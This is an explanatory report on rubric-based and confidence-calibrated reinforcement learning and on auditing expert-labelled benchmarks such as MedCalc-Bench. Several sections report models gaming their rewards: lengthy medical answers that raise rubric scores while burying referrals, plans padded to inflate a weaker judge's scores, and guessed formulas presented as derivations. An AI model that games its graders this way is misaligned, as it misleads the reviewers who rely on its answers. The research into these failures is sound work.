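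The score is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

R = Σ w_i c_i / Σ w_i

Here w_i is the weight of criterion i, and c_i is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The weights add up to 3.9, so answer A scores 0.3/3.9 = 0.08 and answer B scores 2.9/3.9 = 0.74. Answer B used the right physics but made an error in the last calculation. A program that checked only the final temperature would give both answers zero, so training could not favour answer B.

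The weights come from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which assigns them to essential, important and optional criteria and to "pitfalls", which are common or dangerous errors. An answer earns credit for avoiding a pitfall, so "I don't know" would score 0.9/3.9 = 0.23, more than the confident wrong answer.

To turn the scores into a training signal, developers commonly compare several answers to the same question:

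advantage = (R − average R of the group) / standard deviation of R in the group

If four answers score 0.08, 0.08, 0.74 and 1, the average is about 0.48. Training makes the two answers above the average more probable and the two below it less probable. If all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from the question. This is a particular problem with self-consistent errors, because every answer may be as wrong as answer A. Developers would then probably need to fine-tune the model on a worked solution first, so that some of its answers avoid the error.

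### Rubrics by scientists and physicians

OpenAI worked with 45 scientists, from doctoral candidates to professors, on the research part of a test described in *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The scientists wrote problems from their own specialities that should take a researcher at least three to five hours, and at least two other experts reviewed each problem. Each problem has a 10-point rubric that covers the intermediate steps as well as the conclusion. An answer needs at least 7 points to pass, so it can pass even if it misses something important.

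OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) includes part of a rubric for a question about phthalocyanines, a family of ring-shaped molecules. One criterion concerns the limits of the traditional way to make them. An answer earns a full point for explaining that all the nitrogen bridges in the ring form at once, which leaves chemists little control over them. It earns half a point for mentioning limitations in general, and nothing for an incorrect analysis.

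GPT-5 marks the answers, because marking them all would take experts too much time. According to the paper's guidelines, model and human judgements did not meaningfully differ when both used the rubric. But OpenAI acknowledges that marking a long answer against a rubric is less objective than checking a final result.

In December 2025, GPT-5.2 led with 25% on the research problems. In May 2026, the top score listed on Wizwand's *Scientific research reasoning on FrontierScience Research* was 33.4%, for Seed-2.0-Pro. These scores are out of date because developers have since released much stronger models. OpenAI had discarded or changed problems on which its own models did well, which probably lowered those models' scores relative to other companies' models.

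Physicians wrote the criteria for each of the 5,000 medical conversations in HealthBench, another OpenAI test, and some criteria carry negative points. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* counts "explaining uncertainty without overstating confidence" as part of a good answer about health, so a rubric like this can address false confidence directly.

In a 2026 version, HealthBench Professional, physicians from the relevant specialities answered the same questions as the models, with unlimited time and web access. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) report that a version of GPT-5.4 for clinicians scored higher than the physicians. However, a rubric score measures how many listed criteria an answer meets, and later experiments with rubric training show that this can differ from how good the answer is.

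### Do experts have to write the rubrics?

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o, rather than experts, generated a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question from a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini judged the model's answers.

The researchers compared this with training in which the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA, in relative terms. Its advantage was much smaller when the judge giving the 1-to-10 ratings could see a reference answer. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench test, so a model that had learned to satisfy that judge would have scored well. GPQA, where the gain was smaller, largely avoids this problem because it is multiple choice.

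In a separate experiment, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others, which let them compare model-written rubrics with the physicians' own.

| What the judge used to score answers in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
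| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Model-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians' when the model had a reference answer. The expert's knowledge of the right answer may matter more than who writes the criteria. If so, experts could save time by checking the reference answer and letting a model draft the rubric. They should still add the pitfalls themselves, because a model given only the correct answer may leave out the wrong answers that other models give confidently.

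In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (December 2025) used no expert time during training. Llama 4 Maverick extracted research goals from published papers, along with criteria that a good plan for reaching each goal should meet. Another model reduced these to a rubric of ten criteria per goal. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters then learned to write research plans, and a frozen copy of the same model scored them using the rubric, which the model in training could not see.

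At the end, 25 machine-learning specialists compared plans from before and after training for 100 goals. Three of them judged each pair, with 45 minutes per judgement, for a total of 225 hours. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of the comparisons, and the average plan rating rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. They also considered 84% of the criteria necessary for a good plan.

However, the experts chose the trained model's plan as more feasible only 36% of the time, and as clearer 44% of the time. The researchers did not carry out the plans, so they don't know which would have worked. The paper's appendix gives example plans, and any figures in them are a model's proposals, not research findings.

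Goel and colleagues also had three frontier models make the same judgements as the experts. After correction for chance, the models' majority verdict agreed only weakly with the experts' consensus (kappa = 0.297). A judge this noisy can still show which of two models is better over many questions, but its verdict on a single answer is unreliable.

During training, the frozen copy's scores kept rising after those from a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4, had stopped. The later plans contained superfluous details that may have led the weaker judge to score them too highly. The researchers noticed the problem because they had a stronger model to compare with, and they used an earlier version of the trained model for their main results. A company training the most capable model has no stronger one to use, so the paper recommends human experts for these checks.

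### Credit for missing content

A judge can award points for things an answer doesn't contain. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model said only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gave it credit for asking.

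To measure how often this happens, the researchers took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for some criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it, leaving the general statements. GPT-4o-mini still awarded the credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted general statements and kept the required content, the two judges awarded the credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases respectively, so removing the required content did lower their scores, but by far too little.

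In the helium example, a model could write that "one must consider whether heat can escape" and then use the wrong rule. If the judge gives full credit for the first criterion, answer A's score rises from 0.08 to 0.33. Training on such scores would teach the model to mention the right idea without using it, which would make its errors harder for readers to spot.

Fan and Yoon's remedy has the judge give three scores for each criterion and count only the lowest:

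credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

Satisfaction measures whether the answer meets the criterion, coverage measures whether it includes the required content, and support measures whether the evidence backs up that content. As a further check, a small model answers multiple-choice questions using only the answer under review. During training, another model rewrites unclear criteria, for example changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location".

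The new method scored 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points higher than standard rubric training on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. Its lead over the best of the other training methods was only 0.2 to 1.8 points. The researchers trained each version once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

Removing the evidence checks from the method lowered the score by 1.2 points on a hard version of HealthBench and 2.6 points on a test with dental X-rays. Keeping the original criteria and weights throughout training lowered it more, by 3.2 and 4.4 points. An expert who writes a rubric should therefore say exactly what the answer must contain, because a judge will often accept a vague approximation.

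### Higher scores, worse answers

Adding up rubric points can reward bad answers even if the judge marks every criterion correctly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical rubrics, then scored their answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage measured how well the answers met detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness was based on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer stated an emergency referral clearly.

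After training, the smaller model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. It wrote nearly 11,000 characters in reply to the single sentence "My baby has a fever" and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in a long text.

According to the paper, a model can make up for a missed decision by collecting easy points elsewhere. Before any training, the researchers edited answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points.

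They then trained the same model with different ways of combining the criteria.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum of separate criteria, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if a whole group holds | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
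| Rewritten groups that also name a disqualifying failure | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shorter answers hardly helped, so length was not the main cause. Grouping helped more, but even the best version scored 17 points lower on appropriateness than the untrained model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rather than physicians, judged the answers against the physicians' criteria, although a second judge ranked the methods almost the same way.

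With the standard method, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine and 11.2 in science, but rose by 16.0 in creative and other writing. Grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points in science, compared with 7.5 for the rewritten groups. The science result is uncertain because two judge models that compared answers without a rubric disagreed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in about 1% of the pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna in about 90%. Scientists would have to read the answers to determine which judge was right.

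Grouping criteria in the helium rubric would usefully lower the score for a correct answer with no working. A bare "476 K" scores 0.49 under the original rubric because it gives the right temperature and avoids the wrong rule. If the criteria about heat, the right rule and the wrong rule count only together, that answer scores 1.0/3.9 = 0.26, while Answer B still scores 0.74. But "I don't know" then scores zero, less than the confident wrong answer, so a developer who groups the criteria needs another way to reward honest uncertainty.

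### Right answers by invalid shortcuts

Rewarding only the final answer can also teach a model to guess. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) examined 3,528 solutions by 11 models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They looked for correct answers reached without a valid derivation, for example by recalling a formula and checking only that it was plausible. The share of correct answers that relied on such shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for the older GPT-4.1.

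Shortcuts were rare on easy problems. They appeared in 2.2% of solutions to textbook questions, compared with 28.3% for competition problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam. These figures include solutions with right and wrong answers.

Some of these cases matter more to a scientist than others. One problem asked for six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. The model estimated their size, searched nearby and found them. This bypassed the number theory the problem was meant to test, but anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying. The physics cases are more worrying. In two thirds of the shortcuts there, the model asserted a formula without deriving it, and many of the formulas were wrong. A reader would see a standard-looking equation with no sign that the model had guessed it.

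To check the method, 21 experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions, one expert per solution, and found shortcuts in 35.2% of them. A panel of three models agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the solutions (a kappa of about 0.45). The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts found and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Agreement was higher than in the study of research plans, though the tasks differ. Using such a panel as the only source of a reward would still be risky, because the model being trained could learn to write the kinds of shortcuts the panel misses.

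Ren and colleagues used the experts' labels to write instructions that discouraged shortcuts and let the model say it couldn't solve the problem rigorously. With one of the stricter versions, the shortcut rate for three strong models fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and their accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The models declined to answer 22.5% of the problems, up from none. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts.

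The loss was larger in physics, where the share of correct and properly derived answers fell from 26.7% to 20.9%. The models apparently gave up on some problems they could solve. A developer who adds a rubric criterion for proper derivation could cause the same loss, and should include problems where a numerical search or a well-known formula is acceptable.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A different reward can teach a model to lower its confidence when it is likely to be wrong. The model gives an answer and a probability that the answer is right, and receives

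reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, q is the stated confidence, and the second term is the Brier score. A wrong answer costs 0.95² = 0.90 at 95% confidence but only 0.3² = 0.09 at 30%.

The best policy is to report the true probability. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. On average, the reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

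The last term is zero when q equals p and reduces the reward otherwise. The table shows the effect for an answer with a 30% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.00 | −0.90 | −0.33 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.05 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.05 |

A model that accurately states the probability p that its answer is right earns p² on average, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the separate reward for being right, a model could write nonsense, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score.

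Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score forecasts, can encourage wrong answers. With that penalty, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn about −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would earn zero, so the model would learn to prefer the wrong answer.

Damani and colleagues tested the reward by training Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and on six other sets, including GPQA.

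| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the new reward almost removed the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. Telling the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced the error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from training.

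Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used a slightly different form of the same reward. On factual questions, the calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% before training to 3.9% afterwards.

They also trained a model to insert a marker in its reasoning wherever it was unsure of a fact. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and earned nothing with it. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that contained a marker rose from 38% to 59%, which still left 41% without one. The marker could help a reviewer more than a single confidence percentage at the end, because it shows which step to check.

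### When a model never tries low confidence

Reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that the model produces. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), three models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers before training, even though many answers were wrong. If a model never states 20% confidence, training can't reinforce that response, even where it would have earned a higher reward than stating 95%.

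The researchers trained one of these models, Qwen3-8B, with Damani's reward. Its calibration error fell, but its confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model had mainly learned to state a more suitable average confidence. Its accuracy dropped by 39.1% between an easier and a harder mathematics test, while its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

The proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model on a wide range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning. The researchers sample 50 answers to each question and set a target for each one:

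target confidence = ½ (share of the 50 answers that are right) + ½ y

If 20% of the answers are right, each right answer gets a confidence target of 60% and each wrong one 10%. Training uses equal numbers of examples for every target value. The model learns confidence targets from all the answers but reasoning only from the right ones, so that it does not copy its mistakes. Across 16 sets of questions and five ways of rewarding confidence, this improved calibration and helped separate right answers from wrong ones, while accuracy stayed similar.

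This could be particularly useful for self-consistent errors. If a model gives the same wrong answer 50 times, the target for that answer is 0%, which the model would almost never have produced by itself. But setting that target requires someone who knows the answer is wrong.

### What expert labels add

In these experiments, a program could check each answer against an existing key. Experts are more useful where the key is missing or unreliable. If 18% of the reference answers are wrong, as in the sample from Humanity's Last Exam, a model that is always right but can't identify the faulty references gets the most reward by stating 82% confidence in every answer, so training would make it underconfident. If the model can predict a wrong reference answer, it gets more reward by giving that answer with high confidence.

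A rubric could supply the right-or-wrong verdict that open-ended research questions lack. A developer could set y to 1 if an answer earns at least 7 of 10 points, and ask the model for the probability that its answer will reach that score. But the reward would then depend on the judge, and a judge that gives credit for missing content would teach the model to be confident in empty answers. Experts would need to mark a random sample of the answers themselves.

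A model needs questions of varied difficulty to learn when low confidence is appropriate, and experts can also help choose these. Predictability ratings, like those experts gave in Sehwag and colleagues' test, could help developers find questions likely to expose overconfidence before they pay for full answers.

The gains from confidence training carry over only partly to new subjects. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the calibration error on the six other question sets was less than half that of ordinary reinforcement learning, but seven times as high as on the questions the model had trained on. When they trained on mathematics instead, the error was 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects, compared with 0.26 and 0.49 for ordinary reinforcement learning. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

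These models had about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and no experiment trained a model on experts' verdicts in one science and tested it in another. A frontier model may transfer the habit better. Until someone tests this, a developer who has trained a model on physicists' verdicts should expect some improvement in chemistry, but should still collect chemists' verdicts before relying on the model's stated confidence there.

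## Measuring whether expert review made the model more reliable

If a model makes fewer errors after training on expert corrections, the experts may not be the reason. Extra training of any kind can help, and developers often change several things at once. To measure the experts' contribution, a developer needs to compare the model with a second copy that had the same training except for the experts' corrections.

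### A fair test

Both copies should start from the same saved version of the model and train on the same questions for the same amount of time. Instead of the expert's corrections, the second copy can train on the uncorrected answers, to test whether the corrections helped, or on another model's corrections, to test whether they needed to come from an expert. A developer deciding whether to pay for experts needs the second comparison.

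Neither copy should have seen the test questions. People who did not write the training corrections should decide the correct answers to those questions. Otherwise, a model could score well just by learning one group's habits. Graders should not know which copy wrote an answer.

*Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) shows one way to divide questions between teaching and testing. From 1,500 questions about values derived from clinical trial data, the researchers randomly drew 299, about 20% of each type, to teach the system. They then froze everything it had learned and tested it on the other 1,201. They used reference answers in place of expert corrections. Because every type of question appeared in both groups, the design tests whether a correction carries over to similar questions. To test whether it carries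 over to new types, a developer would have to hold out some types completely.

The test should also include several kinds of question for each corrected error. For the helium problem, these could be:

| Question | Example | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | The same compression, described differently | The model memorised the wording |
| Neighbouring | Air instead of helium, or expansion instead of compression | It learned the answer but not the principle |
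| Contrasting | A cylinder kept at constant temperature | It now applies the correction where it doesn't belong |
| Unrelated | Chemistry questions it used to get right | The training did damage elsewhere |

Accuracy alone can't show whether high-confidence errors became rarer. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions right, and half its errors, or 5% of all answers, have a stated confidence of at least 90%. Training might raise accuracy to 93% by fixing only lower-confidence errors, which would leave high-confidence errors at 5%. Or accuracy might stay at 90% while high-confidence errors fell to 2%, which would be more useful to a reader who can't check the answers. The developer should choose the confidence threshold before seeing the results, and also count the right answers that the model withholds after training.

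Training results also vary by chance. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports three runs of the same rubric training, which scored 24.3, 28.4 and 25.1 for the appropriateness of medical answers. If each copy is trained only once, a four-point gap between them may therefore be due to chance. It is safer to train each copy several times and compare the averages.

### How many questions the test needs

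Suppose expert review reduces a model's error rate from 10% to 7%. The usual standard is to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% chance of reporting one where none exists. If each copy answers different questions, the number needed per copy is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% standards. With these figures,

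n = 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.0651) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,350

or 2,700 questions in total.

It is cheaper to give both copies the same questions. Two copies of one model will make many of the same errors, and those questions say nothing about which copy is better. Only questions that one copy gets right and the other gets wrong matter:

n = 7.84 × (b + c) / (b − c)²

Here b is the share of questions that only the expert-trained copy gets right, and c is the share that only the other copy gets right. Testing both copies on the same questions reduces the number needed, by an amount that depends on how many errors they share. If both are wrong on the same 5% of questions, b is 5%, c is 2%, and the test needs about 610 questions. If their errors were unrelated, it would need about 1,350, still half the original total.

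Settling the answers takes most of the time. At about 2.2 blind reviews per answer and half an hour per review, 610 questions would take about 670 hours and 2,700 would take nearly 3,000 hours.

High-confidence errors are rarer than errors overall, so measuring a change in them takes more questions. GPT-5's rate on the medical exam questions was 3.4%. Detecting a fall to 2.4% would take about 4,400 questions per copy of the model if the copies answered different questions. Rewording the same questions can't replace adding new ones, because a model that fails one version will often fail the others.

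### An audit of medical calculations

The most complete published example comes from medicine. In MedCalc-Bench, released in 2024, a model reads a patient's case and calculates one of 55 medical scores. For the reference answers, its creators used GPT-4 to extract the relevant values from each case and wrote programs to compute the score. *Scalably Enhancing the Clinical Validity of a Task Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) checked the answers to all 1,047 test questions.

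One question concerned a man with diabetes whose blood had become dangerously acidic. It asked for his albumin-corrected anion gap, which helps doctors find the cause. The calculation compares charged substances in the blood and adjusts for albumin, a protein:

corrected gap = sodium − chloride − bicarbonate + 2.5 × (4 − albumin)

The patient's sodium was 136, his chloride 101 and his bicarbonate 5, so his anion gap before correction for albumin was 30, well above normal. The reference answer for the corrected gap was −2.75, because GPT-4 had used an albumin value of 17.1 in the calculation 30 + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1). But 17.1 was his haemoglobin, and no one could have that much albumin. The case did not give his albumin level, so the right response was that the corrected gap could not be calculated, but a model that gave this response would have been marked wrong.

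To find such errors, the researchers first had Gemini 2.5 Pro check every reference answer five times using web search. They flagged the 279 answers (26.6%) that Gemini rejected in at least four of the five checks. A physician reviewed seven flagged answers from his specialty and agreed with Gemini on all of them.

Gemini then worked out every answer again without seeing the original, also five times. At least four of the five runs agreed on 887 questions, and the researchers used the agreed answer as the new label. For 220 of these questions, the new label differed from the original by more than 5%. For another 66, the agreed answer was that the score could not be calculated. In total, 286 of the 1,047 original answers (27.3%) were likely wrong or belonged to questions with no computable answer. An earlier version of the paper divided by 887 instead and reported 32.2%.

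Three physicians, specialists in paediatrics, anaesthesiology and oncology, calculated the answers to 50 of the most disputed questions without seeing the original or new labels. Their answers matched the new labels on 37 questions (74%) and the original labels on 10 (20%).

The 20% suggests that some of the flagged answers were right. It doesn't show how often the original labels were right overall, because the researchers chose questions on which the two sets of labels disagreed strongly. If the original labels were right on 20% of all 286 flagged answers, about 229 would be wrong, or 22% of the test. The true share of wrong answers could be higher, because Gemini could not settle 160 questions and may have missed errors elsewhere.

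The new labels also differed from the physicians' answers on 13 of the 50 questions, even though at least four of Gemini's five runs had agreed on each label. Some of these differences may be due to errors that Gemini repeated across runs, and others to errors by the physicians, since only one answered each question. The physicians were also authors of the study, although working blind reduced the risk that they would favour the new labels.

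The paper estimates that, across the whole test, the original labels were off by at least 19.8% on average and the new ones by at most 9.3%. The estimate assumes that the two sets of labels agree to within 5% on all 761 unflagged questions. But 160 of those questions have no new label, so the 9.3% figure is less certain than it seems.

Some questions had more than one defensible answer. Many cases described weeks of treatment without saying which day the score was for. In others, the answer depended on which guideline the reader used. For example, older US guidance used a factor of 12 to convert methadone doses above 60 mg a day to their morphine equivalent, while the current guidance uses 4.7. A daily dose of 80 mg of methadone therefore counts as either 960 mg or 376 mg of morphine.

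### Training on the old and new labels

Ye and colleagues then tested whether the labels affected what a model learned. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning on the same 4,593 questions in the same order. The training runs differed only in whether the reward came from the original labels or from Gemini's new ones.

On the 50 questions that physicians had answered, the copy trained on the new labels was right about 52% of the time and the other copy about 38%. The difference was 13.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 10.6 to 16.6. That interval seems to reflect only how much each copy's score varied during training, and not the uncertainty from having just 50 questions, on which 13.5 points is about 7 answers. If the copies differed on 30% of the questions, for example, an interval that included that uncertainty would run from about −1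 to 28 points.

A larger test makes it much less likely that the gain was due to chance. On the 887 questions with new labels, the copies scored 71.4% and 62.6%, a gap the paper reports as 8.7 points. The same copy scored higher when the researchers varied the training settings. But Gemini supplied the answers for both this test and one copy's training, so that copy may have gained partly by learning to answer like Gemini.

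Much of the gain may also come from learning when not to answer. The original labels always gave a value, so the copy trained on them was never rewarded for replying "unknown". The physicians gave a number for only 34 of the 50 questions and apparently considered most or all of the rest impossible to calculate. Those questions alone could account for a gain of seven answers. Such a gain would still be valuable, because a model that replies "unknown" when the albumin value is missing avoids a high-confidence error. But the experiment did not measure confidence, so it can't show how many such errors disappeared.

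The researchers also tested both copies on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and on two later versions of MedCalc-Bench whose creators had replaced or changed most of the questions. They ran each test with two settings for how randomly the model chose its words.

| Test | Advantage of the new labels, less random | Advantage of the new labels, more random |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1.0 points | 0.2 points |
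| MedCalc-Bench v1.2 | 1.1 points | 0.2 points |
| MedCalc-Bench Verified | 1.9 points | 1.4 points |

The new labels led to higher scores every time, by 0.93 points on average (95% interval 0.4 to 1.5). This interval may be too narrow because it is based on 150,048 answers to only 3,126 questions. Even so, the better labels do not seem to have harmed related skills, and most of their benefit did not carry over to other tests.

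The experiment is good evidence that faulty labels can make a model less reliable, but much weaker evidence about the value of experts. Gemini made all the new training labels, and the physicians' answers were used only in the test. To measure what physicians add, researchers would need to train a third copy of the model on labels that physicians had corrected.

They would also need to compare training with giving the model the formula. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, found more than 20 errors in the programs behind the reference answers. One program, for example, gave no points for liver disease because the term was misspelled. When he put the formula or scoring rules in the prompt, the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, rose from 51.9% to 81.5% without any training. He used a different model and a later version of the test, so this gain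 isn't directly comparable with the gain from new labels. But if a developer can prevent an error by supplying a formula, there is little reason to spend physicians' time training the model to remember that formula.

### Expert feedback compared with other feedback

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) comes closer to testing human corrections. The study's own researchers examined 600 training items that ask a model to turn a plain-language request into a database query. One researcher proposed corrections and another checked them, and they corrected 372 items. Five models trained on the corrected set scored 5.7 to 12.1 percentage points higher than the same models trained on the original set, on a test whose answers other people had corrected. No model was trained on machine-made corrections, so the result doesn't show that the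 corrections had to come from people.

Earlier studies reported that models learn mathematics almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in one such dataset were right. After removing these, they trained a model on wrong answers alone. It scored 9 points lower on a mathematics test than a model trained on right answers, and no higher than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format.

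The wrong answers had come from the same model before training, so it could easily produce them again. The model trained on them received far more reward than the one trained on right answers, and it explored fewer alternatives. This suggests that a wrong reference answer is especially harmful when it matches an error the model already tends to make, because training then reinforces the error.

Expert feedback seems to help most where other models' labels are weak. In *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026), a small model was trained on other models' labels to find evidence of particular drugs in reports. Adding expert feedback raised its F1 score from 0.602 to 0.684. The largest gains were for rare or poorly defined categories such as benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives. The scores for cocaine and ketamine hardly changed, and those for injection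 equipment and straws fell slightly.

More expert feedback doesn't always bring further gains. Agarwal and colleagues trained their article-screening model on different numbers of expert notes, and adding notes did not steadily reduce the number of ineligible articles it accepted. They trained the model only once for each number of notes, so some of the variation may be chance. In Qiu and Agarwal's small pilot, verified corrections brought no clear benefit.

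Results for rubrics are mixed. *APTER* (2026) trained a model with rubrics drawn from criteria that experts had set for a whole field, and compared them with rubrics written separately for each question. The expert-based rubrics raised the HealthBench score from 47.3 to 50.5. But the two sets of rubrics also differed in structure, so the gain may not come from the experts. In the most direct comparison, by Gunjal and colleagues, physicians' rubrics did about as well as those a model wrote from a reference answer.

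Two other studies suggest that rubrics work better when they fit the model. *EvoRubrics* (2026) found that fixed external rubrics raised a small model's HealthBench score from 12.6 to 15.8 but lowered its score on another medical test from 15.1 to 11.4. Rubrics generated by a copy of the model worked better. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) had a model research each question and write its own rubric. On tests of expert knowledge, these rubrics worked better than both those supplied with the questions and those written by GPT-5, though at first they made the model worse at research tasks. Neither study was designed to compare experts with models.

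Some experiments use a model in place of an expert, which costs less but can't show what a real expert knows. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) used GPT-5-nano to write two kinds of comments on mathematics answers, one in the precise style of a professional reviewer and the other in the casual style of an ordinary user. Training on the professional comments raised accuracy by 8.3 points, and training on the casual ones raised it by 5.8, about 70% as much.

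*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes using feedback from a simulated expert to improve a model that scores answers during training. The feedback helped when the scoring model was Qwen3-8B, but with Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model, putting the feedback in the prompt generally did no better than ordinary instructions. Stronger models may need less guidance of this kind, but the study covered only two tasks.

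### When expert corrections make a model worse

Training on expert corrections can also increase errors. Abridge, a company whose software drafts notes for clinicians, studied the changes clinicians made to drafts from 30,000 patient visits. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Actionable Feedback* that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition that the model's input did not support. These additions were not necessarily wrong, because a clinician may have examined the patient or talked to a colleague and learned something that was not in the input.

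The real edits are private, so the researchers simulated edits using a public dataset of hospital records. Three small models wrote patient summaries, and GPT-5.5 revised them to match the ones clinicians had written for the same patients. The researchers then trained each model on its revised summaries. After training, the models' summaries included more of what clinicians considered important, but also more unsupported claims. One model's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale.

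Nurse practitioners compared the trained and untrained models' summaries for 10 hospital stays. They found the untrained model's summary better supported by the records in eight cases. The researchers then removed the unsupported edits and trained the models again. This time the trained model's summary was better supported in three cases and about equally well supported in six. Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate, but automatic measures also showed that removing those edits prevented most of the damage.

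The same could happen in science. A chemist might correct a model's answer using an unpublished experiment. If the training example contains the right value but not the evidence, the model may learn to state precise values that it has no basis for. A fair test could detect this by including questions that lack the information needed to answer them and counting how often each copy answers anyway.

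### What developers have published

Unusually for a company, Abridge published evidence that a plausible way of using expert feedback can backfire. But the training experiment in its study used simulated edits and small open models, so it does not show how real edits affect Abridge's product.

The largest developers have published expert-written tests and their own models' scores, as OpenAI did with FrontierScience and HealthBench. These scores show how well a model performs, but not how much expert review contributed. No large developer appears to have published a comparison between a frontier model trained with scientists' corrections and a copy trained without them, or the rate of high-confidence errors before and after expert review.

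Published scores can also be hard to compare because tests change. In January 2026 Anthropic reported MedCalc-Bench results for its Claude models without saying which version of the test it had used. Ye and colleagues ran two of those models on the original version and a later one.

| Model | Anthropic's figure | Original version | Version 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.9% | 50.7% | 65.3% |
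| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.4% | 62.6% | 80.5% |

Anthropic had probably used the original version. Switching to the later version raised the scores by 15 and 18 points, more than the gain from training on better labels. A developer that used the original version before an expert programme and the later version afterwards could therefore report a large improvement even if the experts had not improved the model.

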